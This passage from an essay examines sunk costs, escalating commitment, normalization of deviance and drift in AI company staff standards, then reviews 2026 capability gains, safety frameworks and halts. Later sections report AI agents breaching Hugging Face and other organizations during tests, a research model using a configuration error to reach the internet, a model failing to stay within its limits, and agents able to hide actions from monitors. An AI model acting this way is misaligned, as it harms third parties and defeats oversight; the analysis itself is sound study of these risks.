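| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| An earlier vice-president | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had picked a failing division gave it almost two thirds of the new money, while those who had inherited the failure gave it slightly less than half. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that the students who had picked the division wanted to show themselves or others that they had chosen well. Putting in more money kept open the chance that the division would recover and prove them right.

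Students who chose a division that then did badly had presumably thought it the better prospect, and might have concluded that $10 million was not enough. But preference alone doesn't explain the results, because students who had chosen a successful division gave it less than half of the new money, only a little more than students who had inherited one. Students gave extra money when their own choice had done badly and they had a decision to justify.

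### Sunk costs and their rival explanations

A sunk cost is something already spent that can't be recovered. Economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs, since they are the same whatever one does next. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) that people rarely do.

One of Arkes and Blumer's experiments used real purchases. Sixty people buying season tickets for a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid in full went to 4.11 plays on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Those who had paid more seemed to feel more obliged to use their tickets. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season, so the effect of a past payment evidently weakens with time.

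In another experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar can't detect. A rival had just started selling a better one. Asked whether they would spend the last million to finish their plane, 41 of 48 people said yes. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people whether they would accept a suggestion to spend $1 million on such a plane despite the rival's better one, with no mention of earlier spending, and only 10 said yes.

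However, the plane was also 90% finished, and a nearly finished project differs from a new one, whatever it has cost. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied completion and past spending separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993), and found that only completion made a difference. Henry Moon later found separate effects of both in *Looking Forward and Looking Back* (2001). The sunk-cost effect in the aircraft story therefore comes at least partly from a wish to finish things.

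Another explanation comes from prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss of *x* feels like −2.25*x*^0.88, and a gain of *x* like *x*^0.88.

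Suppose a manager has lost $10 million on a project. She can stop, or she can spend another $5 million for a one-in-three chance of recovering the whole $15 million. If that fails, she loses all $15 million. The expected loss is $10 million either way. But if she measures from where she started, stopping feels like −17.1 and continuing like −16.3 (leaving aside the way people distort probabilities), so she continues.

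If she writes off the $10 million and measures from today, stopping feels like 0. Continuing now gives her a one-in-three chance to gain $10 million and a two-in-three chance to lose $5 million, which feels like −3.7, so she stops. Loss aversion makes her stop in this example, although writers often blame it for escalation. She continues in the first case because she hasn't accepted the old loss, and further losses hurt less than the first did.

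Neither of these accounts is enough alone. Trying to recover losses doesn't explain why Staw's students treated an inherited failure differently from one of their own. Self-justification doesn't explain why people also care about other people's sunk costs, as Christopher Olivola found in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018). In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of several decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that sunk costs, nearness to completion and personal responsibility for the first decision were all associated with more escalation. Many of these studies asked people to imagine being managers, so they are weaker evidence of what managers do.

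Researchers have also looked at real organizations. In *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (1995), Staw and Ha Hoang found that American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they picked early in the annual draft, even after controlling for performance. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the data in 1999 with better controls and found a weaker effect. In 1997, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that Californian banks were more willing to write off bad loans after a change of senior managers. This fits the 1976 experiment, because the new managers hadn't made the loans. But a bank may also change its managers because it has already decided to write off bad loans.

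Later tests have generally found the sunk-cost effect, though often a small one. In 2014, the Many Labs project, in which 36 groups of researchers repeated the same experiments, confirmed it by asking people whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather with a ticket that was either free or paid for. David Ronayne, Daniel Sgroi and Anthony Tuckwell tested it with real effort in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2021). People worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect. Most did, but 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. The researchers attributed about a third of this to people's general attachment to what they own. Because the effort was real, this is better evidence than answers about an imaginary aircraft company.

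### What each would mean for an employee

None of these experiments involved employees of AI companies, so applying their results to such people is inference. An engineer might join a company to work on a model that could do little harm. Two generations later, her manager might ask her to work on one that she thinks could do great harm. She may stay because she has come to see herself as someone who builds these systems, or because leaving would mean that the years she invested there had been a mistake.

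If her view of herself is what keeps her going, it can do so even when nothing goes wrong. Each successful release makes it more natural to accept the next task. She has already done the earlier work, it took great effort, colleagues probably praised her for it, and the new work continues the old. Burger found that the foot-in-the-door technique works best under these conditions. She would also keep this self-image if she moved to a rival company. Someone new to the field would lack it, and would probably be more reluctant than she is to start directly on the stronger model.

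The small request failed with the blood donors when the large one was demanding, but this may not mean that the engineer will refuse. Giving blood is unpleasant for the donor, while working on the next model is probably as pleasant for the engineer as working on the last. Most of the possible harm would fall on other people, so she may not experience the new task as a larger request. If so, she would need no persuading, and the foot-in-the-door effect would hardly matter.

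Escalating commitment depends on bad news. Staw's students did not pour money into a division that was doing well. An engineer who sees only growing sales and satisfied customers has nothing to justify, so escalating commitment would explain little about why she stays. If the model she helped to build turns out to be dangerous, she might work harder on the next one, hoping that a safer model would show she had been right to join. A colleague who arrived last month would find it easier to say that the project had gone wrong, as new bank managers apparently did with loans that other people had made.

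The wish to finish applies more to a single model than to the whole sequence of models. A training run has an end, and a researcher who considers leaving a month before it can feel that she is abandoning a nearly completed plane. The sequence is never nearly complete, so the wish to finish should weaken just after a release, while her view of herself should influence her as much then as at any other time.

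### Unvested shares

An engineer may also stay for the money, a motive that needs no special psychological explanation. AI companies, like other technology companies, often pay employees partly in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares.

Suppose an employee receives 4,800 shares that vest in equal monthly parts over four years. After 18 months, she owns 1,800 of them and 3,000 have yet to vest. At $100 a share, leaving would cost her $300,000. If the next model succeeds and the share price triples, leaving the following day would cost her nearly $900,000. The company may also grant her new shares each year, so that she always has unvested shares to lose.

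The engineer gets the 3,000 shares only if she stays, so even someone who ignored past spending would include them in the decision. The years she has worked are a sunk cost because they are gone whether she stays or leaves. People sometimes call such shares golden handcuffs and mistakenly treat them as a case of the sunk-cost error. Prospect theory may add something, because an engineer who already thinks of the shares as hers will feel their loss more than she would have enjoyed the gain. But $300,000 is a reason to stay even without that feeling.

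Pay also affects the self-perception mechanism. On Bem's theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour only when circumstances don't explain it, and paying people for a small favour weakened the foot-in-the-door effect. An engineer on a very high salary can tell herself that she works for the money. If the theory is right, she should be less attached to the role than a colleague who took a pay cut because he believed in the company's mission. He would be harder to lure away with money and might also find it harder to leave.

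Departure dates could help separate these motives. Resignations should cluster just after large blocks of shares vest if people stay mainly for unvested shares, and after releases or changes of team if they stay because of what they have put into a model. People who stay because of their self-image would have no reason to prefer one date over another. The dates would be only rough evidence, though, since people also leave when a rival makes an offer or a partner finds work in another city.

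The engineer can't run that test on herself, but she could imagine the offer without the history, as Arkes and Blumer did with the aircraft. She could ask whether she would take a job on this model today, for the same pay, if she had never worked on the earlier ones. If she wouldn't, her past work is probably part of what keeps her there. If she would, the good pay may be the only reason.

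## How small breaches change the standard people judge by

Imagining the job offer helps the engineer only if she still judges jobs as she did when she joined. Suppose that in her first year she would have refused to work on a model that could break into other companies' computers, but she now regards such models as normal. She would sincerely accept the offer and notice nothing wrong.

The foot-in-the-door effect and escalating commitment can both lead people to violate a standard they still hold. The man in Milgram's laboratory who said he would not give 450 volts went beyond his own limit. But the standard itself can also change. People judge an act partly by comparing it with similar acts they have accepted before. If the new act is only slightly worse than the last one, they accept it too, and it becomes the benchmark for the next. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick call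 this the induction mechanism. Someone who reasons this way lowers her standards without ever deciding to, and she would notice only if she remembered where she started.

### The penny jars

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) gives the example of an auditor who reviews a client's accounts each year. The auditor will probably refuse to sign illegal accounts in the fourth year if the first three years' accounts were honest, but is more likely to sign the same accounts if the client has bent the rules a little further each year.

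In one experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies, each with a guess at its value, and approved or rejected the guess. Approving meant signing a statement that the guess was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. Half saw accurate guesses for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other half saw guesses that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, everyone saw the same inflated guesses. The group whose guesses rose gradually approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%.

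Greed explains little of this pattern. Approvers earned 4% of each guess they approved, but a computer checked one guess in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved a bad one. Knowingly approving a $14 guess was therefore worth about 6 cents on average. In a later version, participants earned a dollar for each correct judgment, and the gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated guesses, compared with 3% in the other group.

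In another version, participants stopped approving after twelve rounds and guessed the values themselves. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23, so the gradual increase seemed to raise people's own estimates, but only by about a dollar. Someone who thinks a jar holds $11.14 should still reject a guess of $14, so most of the approvals probably had another cause, such as a habit of approving the next guess.

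We can't rely on any of these figures. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report what they know about their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from this paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce them.

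Gino's other work is also in dispute. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* is one of four posts by three behavioural scientists presenting evidence of fabricated data in other papers of hers. Harvard dismissed her in 2025, and she denies falsifying anything. None of this proves that she invented the penny-jar results, since honest experiments also fail to replicate. But this paper does not provide good evidence for the auditor story, which remains a clear hypothesis.

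### Cheating in steps

Gino and Bazerman's participants judged other people's conduct, while *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) examined people's own cheating over several rounds of problem-solving for increasing amounts of money. According to figures from the researchers quoted by Big Think, 50% of participants cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50. Another group could not cheat in the first two rounds. When they could in the last round, also for $2.50 a problem, about 30% did.

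Cheating grew only slightly within the first group, because half of it cheated from the start. Welsh and colleagues explain the gap between 60% and 30% by moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that the usual rules don't apply to what they are doing. But people who had already cheated twice had also learned that nobody caught them, so they might have cheated more because it seemed safer, while thinking it just as wrong as before. The prevention experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risk and bad outcomes just beforehand, which could work under either explanation.

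In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot looked for this change in brain activity. They had 80 volunteers advise a partner on how much money a jar of pennies held, and scanned the brains of 25 of them during the task. In some rounds, the volunteer earned more and the partner lost out if the partner guessed too high. Volunteers exaggerated slightly at first and more as the rounds went on. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as the self-serving lies continued. A larger fall from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following trial.

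This fits the idea that lying had come to feel less bad. But the amygdala also responds to novelty, and its response to many things fades with repetition, so we can't tell from the scans whether guilt faded. Surveys of employees suggest a different role for guilt. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a review of research on people who did something unethical for their employer's benefit, describes a finding that those who felt guiltier afterwards misbehaved more at work. This is only a correlation, and people who misbehave more may feel guiltier because they have more to feel guilty about.

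Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six further experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into continuous cheating. However, Daniel Effron, Christopher Bryan and Keith Murnighan found in 2015 that the odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier, apparently because people regret passing up a last chance. A rise in dishonesty over a session may therefore be partly due to the approaching end, and not only to earlier cheating.

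Ariely co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2025 papers. According to Data Colada, a field experiment he supervised at a car insurance company contained fabricated data. Data Colada's writers don't know who fabricated the data, and Ariely has denied doing so. Nobody seems to have raised similar doubts about the brain scans or Welsh's experiments. Still, the evidence for the whole idea would be stronger if independent researchers had repeated the main experiments with larger groups.

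### When one large step is easier

In the best-documented experiments on the subject, people were more likely to offer a serious bribe when they could do so at once rather than building up to it. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) had participants play a company boss competing for a public contract. Some could first treat an official to a banquet and then invite him on a private holiday, which bought an unfair advantage in the bidding. Others could offer the holiday straight away, and across four experiments they were more likely to offer it. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports that 86 students took part in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues kept the payoffs the same, and participants' opinions of the acts didn't explain the difference. They published their data and materials.

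The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* suggests that people may find it easier to take the benefits of serious corruption in a single act. Someone who takes the gradual route has to do something corrupt twice.

The design of the game may also have contributed. In *Who Doesn't?*, an earlier paper that used a similar game, only players who had paid for the banquet could decide about the holiday. If the 2017 experiments worked the same way, some people in the gradual group never reached the second decision, and the first step gave the group an extra chance to refuse. Graded series outside the game also have this feature, since a person who refuses the first step usually doesn't have to refuse the second.

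In Welsh's experiment, everyone reached the last round whether or not they had cheated before, which may explain part of the disagreement. The first steps also differed. A banquet for an official who is about to award a contract already looks like a bribe, while taking 25 cents hardly looks like theft and a 15-volt shock hardly looks like torture. Small steps may lead people on when the early ones seem harmless and put them off when the early ones seem wrong. No published study appears to have tested this directly. If it is true, our engineer is more likely to be led on, because the first models she worked on probably seemed harmless.

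### The seals on the space shuttle

None of these experiments lasted long enough for an organization to change its standards, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case that took years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite repeated warnings about its rocket boosters.

Each space shuttle booster was built from stacked segments, with two rubber rings in each joint to keep the burning gas inside. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. When engineers found damage after a flight, they recorded it as a sign of danger, investigated it, and explained it. They then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

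| Flight | What engineers found | Why they thought it safe to go on |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a main ring by about a twentieth of an inch | They blamed small holes in the putty that protected the ring, and changed the way workers applied it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | In tests, a ring with more than twice as much erosion still sealed |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past the main ring in two joints | The launch had been the coldest so far, and the backup rings had held |
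| April 1985 | A main ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup | They thought the leak test before launch had missed a fault, and made the test stricter |

Each of these explanations was reasonable, and engineers had tests or calculations to support it. But in 1981 they had treated any erosion as a departure from the design, and by 1985 they were asking whether new damage was worse than the damage on earlier flights that had landed safely. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

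On the evening before Challenger's launch, freezing weather was forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees, and that nobody had proposed such a limit before. Thiokol's own earlier reviews had accepted damage to the rings, so its engineers were arguing against their company's record. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

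Vaughan argued that managers followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule as many people had assumed. In her view, the schedule mattered mainly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as a normal risk. Her account is more persuasive about the organization than about each person in it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, kept his own standard while the official one loosened considerably. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in writing that a seal failure could kill people.

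Hindsight also makes the Thiokol case look clearer than it was. Engineers often find something unexpected, study it and correctly conclude that it is harmless. Those cases get little attention, and at the time they look much like Thiokol's. But NASA did repeat the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. The foam struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

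### Are employees of AI companies "frogboiled"?

People who discuss AI risk on online forums worry that something similar happens to employees of AI companies, and some call it being "frogboiled". The word comes from the tale, which biologists reject, that a frog will stay in slowly warming water until it dies. On this view, a person who joins a company to make AI safer gradually adopts her colleagues' views and ends up defending things that would once have made her leave. Staff could also come to accept a model's bad behaviour in tests, much as the damaged seal was accepted. They record the behaviour, find a plausible explanation and release the model, and if the next model does the same, they can call it normal for these systems.

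The worry that small breaches shift people's standards is reasonable, but it is hard to test by asking them. An employee whose standards have moved will probably say they haven't, and she may well misremember what she used to think. Better evidence would be a dated statement of what she considered unacceptable, written before the question came up, to compare with what she later did. Changes to a company's published safety framework are a poorer guide, because they record the company's decisions rather than what its staff believe.

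Even a clear mismatch wouldn't prove drift, since people can change their minds for good reasons. Suppose an engineer wrote in 2023 that nobody should release a model able to find security holes in software, then helps release one in 2026. She may have learned that such models help defenders more than attackers. If so, she should be able to say what she learned and when. It would look more like drift if she dropped the limit just as the company reached it, if her limits only ever moved in ways that let the work continue, or if the reason she gives was already available in 2023.

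Surveys of the whole staff can also mislead, because people who object may leave. Suppose 40 of 100 employees say that a certain kind of release would be wrong, and a year later 20 of those 40 have resigned. Only 20 of the remaining 80 now object, so the share has fallen from 40% to 25% although nobody has changed their mind. The same sorting problem arises with the men who stayed at Milgram's panel. A researcher would have to follow the same people, including those who left, and ask them each year about the same fixed cases rather than about the latest model, which changes.

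Researchers could also compare employees with outsiders. They could describe a release to security experts who have never worked at an AI company, without telling them what earlier models did, and ask whether they would approve it. If employees accept releases that comparable outsiders reject, their history with earlier models may be the reason. But employees also know more about the safeguards and chose to work at these companies, so a difference in judgment alone wouldn't prove this. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study on AI companies, so the claim that small steps have shifted their employees' standards remains a plausible guess.

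## Where the lines fall between one AI model and the next

The steps between AI models are easier to measure than the standards of the people who build the models. Measurements of these steps show how much an engineer takes on when she agrees to help build one more model, and whether anything along the way gives her a reason to stop.

### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored 130, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167.

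Most of the rise came in small steps. By Epoch's figures of 1 September 2026, new models raised the record on 17 days between GPT-4's release and June 2026, by a median of 2 points. Counting record-setting models released on the same day separately gives 22 steps and a median of 1.2 points. Two of the 17 steps were much larger, at 6.6 points with o1-mini in September 2024 and 6.0 points with o1 that December. These were two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

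An OpenAI engineer mostly sees the gaps between successive OpenAI models. OpenAI beat its own best score on 13 release days between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), by 0.25 to 7.6 points, with a median of 2.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro.

The smaller gaps are hard to detect even with many tests. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, 153.7 to 159.7, includes the best estimates for both the previous record (155.1) and the next one (158.6). But the gaps add up, and GPT-5 scored 2.5 points above o3-pro, OpenAI's previous best, and almost 24 above GPT-4.

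The size of a step also depends on the test. When Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described its performance as similar to Sol's on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead on that index, probably because the company had released a new version of the index in between. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but acknowledged that no single objective measure of progress exists.

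METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in 2026, it was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years, or roughly eight doublings. Each doubling adds more time than all the earlier ones combined. For example, going from 8 hours to 16 adds 8 hours, slightly more than all the growth before it. So successive models can be fairly evenly spaced on Epoch's index while the gaps between their METR horizons, in hours, keep growing.

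Neither scale measures harm. A two-point gain on Epoch's index could come from better algebra or from better hacking, and a model that works on its own for 16 hours could use that time to fix software or to break into it. An engineer worried about catastrophe needs a line based on what a model could do to people.

### The lines that developers drew

Some AI companies have tried to draw such lines in published policies called safety frameworks. In these policies, a developer names levels of dangerous ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and promises extra safeguards or a halt when a model reaches one.

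OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the areas the framework covers, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches "Critical", the promise also covers development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

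OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise new kinds of attack on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish.

These conditions are much more precise than "dangerous", but applying them still takes judgment. Two experts could look at the same results and disagree about how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a target has to be. OpenAI's staff took more than three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra met the conditions to concluding that it did.

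Neither threshold requires OpenAI to stop for good. Each sets out what the company must do before it continues, and work resumes once the company decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also ties safeguards to capability. It used to include a stronger promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, effective February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

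The usual argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. That may be right, but the condition will seldom be met if rivals stay as close as they have been. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Anthropic may judge its lead by other measures, including models it hasn't released. Still, an employee who joined because of the original pledge could no longer rely on it, and she might have been counting on it to set the point where the company would stop on her behalf.

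### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a label it applied as a precaution in February 2026. The table shows that decision alongside the general scores, all of which come from Epoch's September figures except Astra's.

| OpenAI model | Released | Epoch score | Gain over OpenAI's previous best | Cybersecurity rating |
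|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 4.78 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | First treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.06 | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 5 | First named Critical |

GPT-5.3 Codex brought one of the smallest gains in general ability in OpenAI's whole series, and in the table only Sol's gain was smaller. Yet it was the first model that OpenAI thought might be dangerous enough in cybersecurity to need special safeguards before release. Astra, by contrast, brought both a large general gain and a change of rating.

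OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have come across those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and during it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

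Astra's release began two days after OpenAI rated it Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber capabilities and warned that its new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Crossing the highest threshold in the framework therefore led to a delay of several weeks, stronger safeguards and a restricted release. This response follows the framework, provided that the safeguards are as good as OpenAI believes, but many people would expect a much stronger response to a model rated "critical".

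OpenAI also began to change the framework at about this time, Constantin reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing deserves suspicion because a model was nearing the top threshold, but the changes OpenAI had described by then mostly made its rules stricter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tighter isolation of the systems that run model-written code and much wider monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It would look more like drift if a later version of the framework redefined Critical so that Astra fell below it.

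### The halts of 2026

The breach that Constantin's headline mentions took place in July. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the following months OpenAI halted work several times, and so did Anthropic.

| What the company halted | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|
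| OpenAI: research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI checked each kind of work separately and let some resume under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, on the latest models it meant to release | The breach, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Training resumed after two weeks |
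| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Its own models had breached three organizations during tests | Anthropic reported a pause of several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
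| OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, according to Reuters | OpenAI was still citing it in November as a model it had held back |

These halts are evidence against the idea that nobody can interrupt the sequence once it has started. OpenAI stopped expensive work and gave up a release date. But the training halts were short, and each time OpenAI intended to fix a problem and continue. Only GPT-6.1 Astra remained shelved.

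The order of events also matters for anyone who hopes that thresholds will mark the point where models become dangerous. The Hugging Face breach, the most serious incident of the year, happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its highest level. Astra, the first model to receive that rating, took no part in the breach, so the agents that broke in were all running on models OpenAI had rated lower.

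It is uncertain how well OpenAI has repaired its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments before training resumed in October, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

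OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by the company's own employees, and release. A model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. The company accepts that the new requirements slow its releases. If it keeps to them, engineers will for the first time have a scheduled point between models when somebody has to argue that it is safe to continue.

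### The case for small steps

Small steps are also a safety measure, as many people at AI companies argue. A company that releases a slightly stronger model can find out what goes wrong and correct it before building the next. A company that jumped straight from GPT-4 to Astra would have had to discover all of Astra's faults at once, while relying on safeguards it had tested only on a far weaker model.

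OpenAI's figures give this argument some support. Since February the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch. When tested with prompts that try to trick a model into helping with an attack, Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, which checks whether a model will attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than independent ones, but they do show a company finding a fault in one model and training the next to avoid it.

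Small steps can also help people outside the company. If people who defend computer systems are the first to get a model that finds software flaws, they can repair some of those flaws before stronger models reach everyone. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra's strongest cyber capabilities first and then extend access to more defenders.

However, small steps help little if they come too fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every extra point of ability brings ten new faults and that a company's testers can fix 15 faults a month. If the company releases a model one point stronger every month, the testers clear each batch before the next one arrives. If it jumps ten points in one release, customers face 100 faults on the first day, and the testers need almost seven months to fix them. But if the company takes the same one-point steps every two weeks, the testers fix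 only seven or eight faults for every ten that arrive, and the backlog grows to about 25 after ten releases.

In 2026 the gaps between OpenAI's main releases, from GPT-5.3 Codex to Astra, were four, seven, eleven and eight weeks. Whether that is long enough depends on how many faults testers find late, which outsiders can't see. The halts suggest that the gaps were at least sometimes too short, since OpenAI had to stop partway through its work to add protections it decided it should already have had.

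The defence also assumes that dangerous abilities appear gradually, with a mild version before a severe one. Some probably do, but others may not. An attack on a computer system often requires exploiting a whole chain of flaws, and a model that can exploit only nine out of ten can't complete the attack by itself. The next model might add only the ability to exploit the tenth. It would look like another small step on most tests, but it could carry out an attack that the previous model couldn't.

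A company must also be able to undo its mistakes. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw or change it overnight, but one that publishes the weights can't get them back. No one can undo a break-in at another company either.

Gradual release also doesn't prevent harm that happens before release. The Hugging Face breach and the breaches by Anthropic's models happened during tests, and the September escape at OpenAI involved a research model. For small steps to protect people, the steps in training and testing must also be small and well guarded, and the tests must not create new dangers. OpenAI's rule requiring a safety review between stages is at least aimed at this problem.

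Finally, the company has to be willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that it sometimes is. The case also shows that corrections may not last. OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best does what people intend, and emphasized how reliably it stayed within its limits, but the next version did not reliably do so.

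Gradual release can justify the engineer's work on the next model only if it is working for that model, and its success with the last one doesn't prove that it is. She can ask what problems turned up in tests of the last model, whether the company fixed them before starting the next, and whether it has ever withheld a model because of a test. If she can't get answers, she has little reason to believe that the small steps are making anyone safer.

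### The sequence beside Milgram's panel

A teacher in Milgram's experiment could see the last switch from the start and count how many were left, but the sequence of AI models has no last step. The closest equivalent is the top level of a company's own scale. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, so in cybersecurity the company has already passed the last threshold it set in advance. It can set another, but its staff can't yet know where.

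Milgram's steps were all 15 volts, while the gains between OpenAI's models have varied in size by a factor of 30 on Epoch's index. A few were large enough to stand out, which gives engineers more natural places to stop and think than Milgram's teachers had. But large gains may not mark the points where the danger changes. The largest came in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while the first High rating in cybersecurity came with one of the smallest.

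The labels "Danger: Severe Shock" and "Critical" both describe a danger without forbidding anyone to go on. But "Critical" came with a rule, and OpenAI delayed a model to follow it. In this respect, an engineer at OpenAI is better off than the teacher in the obedience experiments.

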